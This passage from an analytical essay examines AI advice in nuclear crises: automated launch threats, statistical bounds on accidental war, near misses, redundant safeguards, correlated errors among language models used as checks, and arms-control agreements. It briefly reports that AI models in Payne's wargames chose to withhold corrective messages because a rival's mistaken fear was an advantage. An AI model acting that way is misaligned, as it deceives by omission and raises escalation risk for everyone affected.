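Schelling imagined handing the threat to a "little black box" that, in a line Johnson quotes, "engulfs us both in war if the right (or wrong) combination comes up". The Soviet Union built a similar system, Dead Hand, but its purpose was to guarantee retaliation. It monitored radiation, ground vibrations and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who made the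 final decision.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation could make a state's offensive threat more convincing. They surveyed British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public about a future Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents read different versions of a Russian threat against NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Some versions were ambiguous, while others explicitly threatened nuclear use, either by human decision or through an automated launch system.

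Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than ambiguous ones and made respondents more willing to give in. All three surveys also produced some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than threats that left the decision to a person, although Schwartz and Horowitz describe this evidence as somewhat inconsistent. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they warn that this advantage could tempt governments to automate their launch decisions.

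Members of the public thought that an automated threat was more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use, but members of Parliament did not. If automation made the threat more convincing to the politicians, it was probably because carrying it out would not depend on a person who might back down, and not because they feared a malfunction. Compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated one also made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, which is a disadvantage for the side making the threat.

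These surveys were about automated launch, not AI advice, and the respondents were not in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them. Still, their findings complicate the argument about AI by giving governments a reason to create the kind of risk that engineers would try to remove. A leader could attempt a weaker version of automated launch by announcing that the government would follow its software's advice, as China might have been doing in the Carnegie workshop.

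Schelling's reasoning also supports an objection to the whole argument. Summarizing the debate on 1914, Jervis and colleagues note bargaining theorists' claim that only the danger of war makes states compromise. If leaders come to believe that AI makes crises harder to control, they may avoid crises or settle them sooner. Johnson adds that a leader may find it less humiliating to back down from a danger that neither side controls, because doing so reveals less about the leader's resolve.

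This works only if leaders know about the danger. In the numerical example, State B gives in because it knows that the risk is 5%. If hidden interactions between the two sides' software added another 5 percentage points, both governments would face twice the risk they thought, and neither would be any more careful. Johnson thinks the extra risk would outweigh any bargaining advantage. He acknowledges that his reasoning is mostly deductive, because there is little evidence on nuclear escalation.

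### What 77 years without an accidental nuclear war can show

At least two rivals have had nuclear weapons since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and there has been no accidental nuclear war in those roughly 77 years. If the risk of such a war is *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of 77 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3.8%. That figure is a 95% upper bound on the yearly risk, meaning that if the true risk were higher, so long a period without an accidental nuclear war would have had less than a 5% chance. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of years and gives 3.9%.

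| Risk of accidental nuclear war each year | Chance of none in 77 years | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 86% |

The record therefore makes the highest risk in the table look unlikely, but does little to distinguish between the others. A risk of 1% a year would have produced a peaceful record almost half the time, and would still make a war in the next 50 years a serious possibility. The record may also be biased, because a large nuclear war would leave fewer people to compile it.

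The absence of accidental nuclear war so far is even weaker evidence about AI's effect on the risk. Suppose the risk was 1% a year until AI advice tripled it three years ago. The chance of three years without an accidental nuclear war would fall only from 97% to 91%, so avoiding one for those three years would be almost no evidence against the increase. Experts can still form a judgement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest ever, and AI Frontiers reports that fears about AI in nuclear decision-making contributed. But the clock reflects the judgement of the people who set it and does not measure a probability.

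The assumption of constant risk is also doubtful, since a day in October 1962 was surely more dangerous than an ordinary day. Counting crises instead of years might be better. If there had been 20 serious nuclear crises and none had led to accidental war, the upper bound on the risk would be about 14% per crisis. In no publicly known nuclear crisis did both leaders rely on AI advice, so the record provides no upper bound on the risk in such a crisis.

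### Two ways to read a near miss

No accidental nuclear war has occurred, so both sides of the debate cite near misses, which can count as evidence of danger or of working safeguards.

Counting near misses is not enough to settle the disagreement, because the yearly risk of war is the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that one of them leads to war. Suppose historians know of 30 near misses in 77 years, or about 0.4 a year. Since none led to war, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/30, or 10%, for the chance that a near miss does so. If the archives then reveal 30 more, the number per year doubles, but the upper bound on the chance that each leads to war falls to 5%. The upper bound on the yearly risk is therefore 3.9% in both cases.

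It is more useful to know how far each event got before something stopped it. Suppose an error has to pass four independent checks to start a war. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 errors in two cases, one where each check misses 10% of the errors that reach it and one where each misses 40%.

| Where the error stops | Each check misses 10% | Each check misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| First check | 900 | 600 |
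| Second check | 90 | 240 |
| Third check | 9 | 96 |
| Last check | 0.9 | 38 |
| Nowhere (war) | 0.1 | 26 |

If the checks are good, almost no errors should reach the last one, so several near misses that only the last check stopped would be a bad sign, even if no war followed. But errors that the first check stops usually leave little trace, so the known record probably makes the checks look worse than they are. Secrecy makes them look better when it hides the worst cases, as it hid the story of B-59 for more than 30 years. Common-cause failures would also let more errors through than one would expect from the table.

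Historians also disagree about which check was the last. Petrov's superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, and Savitsky might have calmed down without Arkhipov. The same problem arises with the false report about a Chinese ship. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) presents the incident as a near-war, and Keating presents it as a sign of the limits of human oversight, though officials caught the mistake before anyone boarded. To judge how dangerous the incident was, investigators would need to know which reviewers had already passed the report and who else could have stopped the operation if those officials had not looked again.

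## Safeguards and how they can fail

In the table of near misses, an error had to pass four independent checks before it could start a war. Real safeguards are seldom fully independent, and they do different jobs. Some remove hidden interactions between systems, while others give people more time, improve their checks or calm the adversary's reaction.

### Separate systems and recorded sources

The simplest way to stop one system from disrupting another is to keep them apart. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) credits the absence of accidental nuclear detonations to isolation, simple mechanical devices and designers who kept software out of critical functions. She would also keep AI out of nuclear command systems, because nobody can yet show that it is trustworthy enough.

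Her examples show how easily people can overlook a link that causes trouble even when no part breaks. A Navy pilot test-firing a dummy missile aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed. An antenna blocked the dummy, so the software instead fired a live missile that was in a better position. In 2005, engineers analysed the American missile-defence system for ways it might launch by mistake. In a fictionalised version of their results, commands meant for a simulator could briefly reach live interceptors after a launch station switched between the two. An order to enable firing and a later order to cancel it also travelled on different channels, so the cancellation could arrive first.

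In a crisis, separation would keep test data off live displays, where such data caused the NORAD alarm of 1979. But it would prevent useful comparisons, such as matching the test launches of October 1962 with the radars that detected them. The Pentagon seems to want more connections. Its Defense Innovation Unit, Agahi reports, plans to develop technology that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data and finds links that analysts might miss. Full separation may also be impractical. The retired American general Shanahan notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them.

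Recording the source of every claim leaves the connections in place but makes them visible. If each warning is labeled with the sensor or document it came from, an analyst can see that two warnings describe the same convoy and count them once. A label on the report about the Chinese ship would have shown that its main claim came from a chatbot. Shanahan proposes that American officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support plans for using nuclear weapons.

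Labels fail when people copy a claim without its source, or when nobody can tell which of ten merged documents a conclusion depends on. Disclosing AI use also becomes less informative as AI becomes more common. If 95% of briefings carry the same notice, a reader learns almost nothing from it.

### Delays and staged alerts

A mandatory delay gives contrary evidence time to arrive. If officers could expose half of the remaining false alarms in every five minutes of checking, only about 6% would remain undetected after 20 minutes. The delay helps only if people use it to obtain new evidence, since they will learn little from rereading the same AI summary.

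Armies sometimes slow down on purpose to reduce civilian casualties, a recognised technique called "tactical patience". The ICRC cites this technique and suggests that militaries may need to design AI advice for human speed.

A 20-minute delay is too long when a missile warning gives a leader seven minutes to decide. An adversary who knew about the delay might also plan to strike during it. Delays are therefore better suited to steps that the other side can see and that are hard to reverse, such as boarding a ship, than to shooting down an incoming missile.

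Staged alerts split one large decision into several smaller ones. Crews might go on standby at a 20% probability of attack, board their planes at 50% and take off at 90%. A small error in the estimate would then change one step instead of the whole response. But the adversary may react to the early stages, as German generals did to Russia's secret preparations in July 1914. Leaders may also find it easier to approve three small steps than one large step with the same result.

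### Training and independent review

A reviewer can act as a second source by looking at the raw evidence before the AI's output. For example, an analyst would read the intercepted message and write down a judgement before opening the AI's summary. The West Point experiment suggests that trained people often resist wrong advice when they can check it this way.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that senior decision-makers help test the systems they will rely on, so that they can recognise failures. It also recommends limiting AI to narrow questions and having people judge an adversary's intentions, much as Zala proposes.

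Independent review of targets takes time. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first weeks of the war with Iran. At half an hour per target, reviewing them would have taken 170 hours of work a day, or about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A large military could supply that many analysts, but they would roughly double the size of the Army's 20-person Maven cell, and a military that adopts AI to save staff will be tempted to leave them out.

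### When two checks fail together

Engineers often make a system more reliable by adding a backup. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that backups also let them calculate levels of reliability they could never demonstrate in a laboratory, by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of errors will together miss 0.01%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from a cause that defeats every check at once, such as a false entry in a database they all use. The table shows how many errors out of a million would get through.

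| Number of checks | All independent | A tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |

When some misses share a cause, two checks miss about 0.11% of errors, roughly 11 times as many as you would get by multiplying their miss rates. A third check would stop only about 80 more per million errors. It would be much better to keep two checks and halve the share of misses with a common cause, which would stop about 490 more per million.

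Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a more general formula. If two checks miss errors at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then the share that both miss is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both rates at 1% and a correlation of 0.1, this again gives about 0.11%.

Language models often make the same mistakes, which matters a great deal because US Central Command has responded to the Minab strike partly by using more AI to verify intelligence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. In *Do Large Language Models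 Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

Forecasting is closer to threat assessment, and the results there are no better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. A forecasting error is not quite the same as a missed mistake, but if two checks each missed 1% of mistakes and their misses were this strongly correlated, 0.77% of mistakes would get past both, and the second check would catch less than a quarter of those the first missed.

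Buying the second model from another company may reduce shared errors only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models judged true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier.

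They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. An officer could ask two models whether State B will attack within 24 hours, and separately whether it will not. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must both be wrong on the same question. But if both wrongly predict an attack and answer no to the second question, the test will not detect the error.

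Safeguards are usually more independent when they use different evidence than when they use different software. Downer notes that aircraft sometimes measure their altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so a fault that affects one measurement may not affect the others. Missile warnings can be checked in a similar way by comparing satellite and ground radar data, as officers did in 1979 and 1980. But separate parts can still fail together if they share an environment or maintenance staff. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet, a failure the industry had considered practically impossible. On a Lockheed airliner, several engines failed because the same staff had serviced all three and left out the same seals.

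### How safeguards can create new failures

Extra safeguards can also make a system more dangerous. Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at American nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), when officials were adding guards in response to the September 11 attacks. He gave three reasons. A new guard can introduce a weakness that affects the whole system, for example by working for the attackers. Guards may do less because they expect others to do the work, which Sagan called social shirking. And people who feel better protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

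A second reviewer may add no benefit if each reviewer becomes less careful because the other is there. Suppose that one careful reviewer working alone misses 10% of mistakes. Two less careful reviewers who each miss 35% will together miss about 12%.

In August 2007, American airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana, a case Sagan describes in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*. Nobody had checked the missiles, because everyone assumed someone else would. The plane spent more than 24 hours on runways without the special guards that nuclear weapons require. An AI-written assessment that passes through five offices could go unchecked in the same way.

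Overcompensation is harder to measure. Downer suggests that it contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, because NASA knew that the seals on its booster rockets were unreliable but was reassured by the backup behind each one. In a crisis where commanders use AI, a new verification tool might stop 60% of mistaken AI-written reports. But if commanders trusted the tool so much that they acted on three times as many reports, they would act on 20% more mistaken ones than before.

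A safeguard can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Downer gives a hypothetical example of an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of disaster is then 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the higher risk of an explosion outweighs the lower risk of losing every engine. Warning sensors involve a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. If any one of three independent sensors can trigger an alert, and each gives a false alarm on 1% of occasions when there is no attack, there will be an alert on about 3% of those occasions. Requiring all three to agree would almost eliminate false alarms, but if each sensor detects 99% of attacks, the system would miss about 3% of them.

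Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts Sagan's warning but points out that it does not show that more guards make a site less safe. The result depends heavily on the numbers assumed. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards then stop 84% of attacks, five stop 56% and six stop none. Bunn assumed instead that each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness to 85% of what it was before. Five guards would then stop 92% of attacks and six would stop 91%. A larger force can also require two people for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one traitor to do damage.

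*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons, common weaknesses and shirking. But a simulation's results depend on its assumptions. Bunn recommends collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. A military could also plant false reports in an exercise and count how many more each additional reviewer catches. Reviewers would probably be more alert than usual if they knew it was a test, so the results would somewhat overstate how well they normally perform.

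### Messages and pauses between adversaries

All of these measures apply within one country, whereas a hotline or an incident notice is meant to weaken the adversary's reaction. If State A explains that its bombers took off because of a false alarm, and State B therefore responds only 70% as strongly, a loop gain of 1.2 falls to 0.84 and the crisis dies down.

The notice has to be believable. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is about to attack. A peaceful government would send such a notice 90% of the time. If a government planning an attack would send a false notice 10% of the time, the notice lowers B's estimate to 10%. If it would send one 60% of the time, the estimate falls only to 40%. A can make the notice more convincing by doing something an attacker would avoid, such as landing the bombers where B's satellites can see them.

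Messages can also fail to arrive. In 1962, the American notice about signalling charges apparently did not reach the Soviet submarine commanders. Or a government may prefer to say nothing, as the models in Payne's games did when they assessed a rival's mistaken fear as an advantage.

An agreed pause would work somewhat like the trading halt of 2010, except that no outside authority could impose it. Two governments might promise not to move more forces for six hours after a collision or shootdown. However, the side that expects to gain from speed has a reason to refuse or cheat, and each would have to monitor the other with the same sensors and software that may have caused the alarm. CSET suggests a related commitment, that the United States not attack an adversary's AI systems where this could cause escalation. This would help avoid leaving a rival's leaders with outdated advice, but cyberattacks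 are easy to hide, so neither side could be sure that the other was keeping its word.

### Reviewing a system that nobody can fully test

Assaad and Williams make four recommendations for states that use AI to advise on the use of force. Trained experts should review each system's safety, then either reject the system or set precautions and list the events that would trigger a new review. The review should consider security, trust and legal liability as well as technical faults. States should document the responsibilities of the software and of the people using it, and train those people. They should also consider setting up an independent regulator, perhaps drawing on the rules for nuclear technology.

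These recommendations conflict with the accompanying argument that realistic tests may be impossible until a leader has acted on a system's advice. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 realistic crises without a failure to establish with 95% confidence that a system gives dangerously wrong advice in fewer than one crisis in 1,000.

Of the recommended safeguards, training is weakened the most. Assaad and Williams say that people can learn how far to trust a system only if trainers can describe the situations in which they will use it, and that trainers are unlikely to be able to do this for decisions about war. Training could still teach leaders to ask where a claim came from, but they could not learn from it how often the system will be wrong in a real crisis.

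A safety review works better, because reviewers can find many faults without simulating a war. They can check whether two warnings depend on one sensor, or whether a model learned only from peacetime data. The missile-defence engineers found the risky link between simulator and interceptor by tracing who controlled what, without launching anything. A review can give good reasons to reject a system, but finding no faults is much weaker evidence that the system is safe. It therefore matters whether reviewers must show that a system is unsafe or developers must show that it is safe, which Assaad and Williams leave open. If reviewers approve every system in which they find no fault, a system that nobody can test will pass easily. If developers have to demonstrate safety, software that predicts an adversary's intentions would probably never pass, while software that tracks satellites might.

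Triggers for repeating a review are a good idea but hard to apply. A new model, a new source of data or a near miss should prompt another review. The start of a crisis should too, since peacetime data are least reliable then, but there would be no time for a review. Reviewers would have to decide beforehand what happens at each alert level, for example by requiring that predictions of intent be switched off in a crisis. Leaders would then lose a familiar tool when they most wanted it, and might overrule the requirement.

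Frequent reviews are unlikely at the Pentagon, which is rushing to field new models and is short of staff to oversee them. CSET warns that fixing one weakness in an AI system can make another worse, so repairs need to be reviewed too.

### What governments have agreed

In 1971, long before modern AI, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and the detection could create a risk of nuclear war. China is not a party to that agreement.

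Newer commitments mostly concern the final order. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan welcomes this non-binding statement but worries that such agreements draw attention away from AI's influence on what leaders believe before they decide.

In a joint 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised more broadly to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The paper does not mention AI, but "informing" could include intelligence and advice. An officer who approved an AI summary without checking it might count as involved. According to Shanahan, an early draft of the American political declaration on military AI contained nearly the same words, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

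Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" is broader, and its announcement does not mention military advice, intelligence or the use of force. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), issued by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

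The compact could still help indirectly, because militaries use commercial models. If a company reported that its model invented details when summarising documents, intelligence agencies could look for the same fault. But a company may not know how its model behaves on classified networks, and governments would not be asked to report their own military incidents. Britain hopes to reach agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, but not Pakistan, North Korea or Israel.
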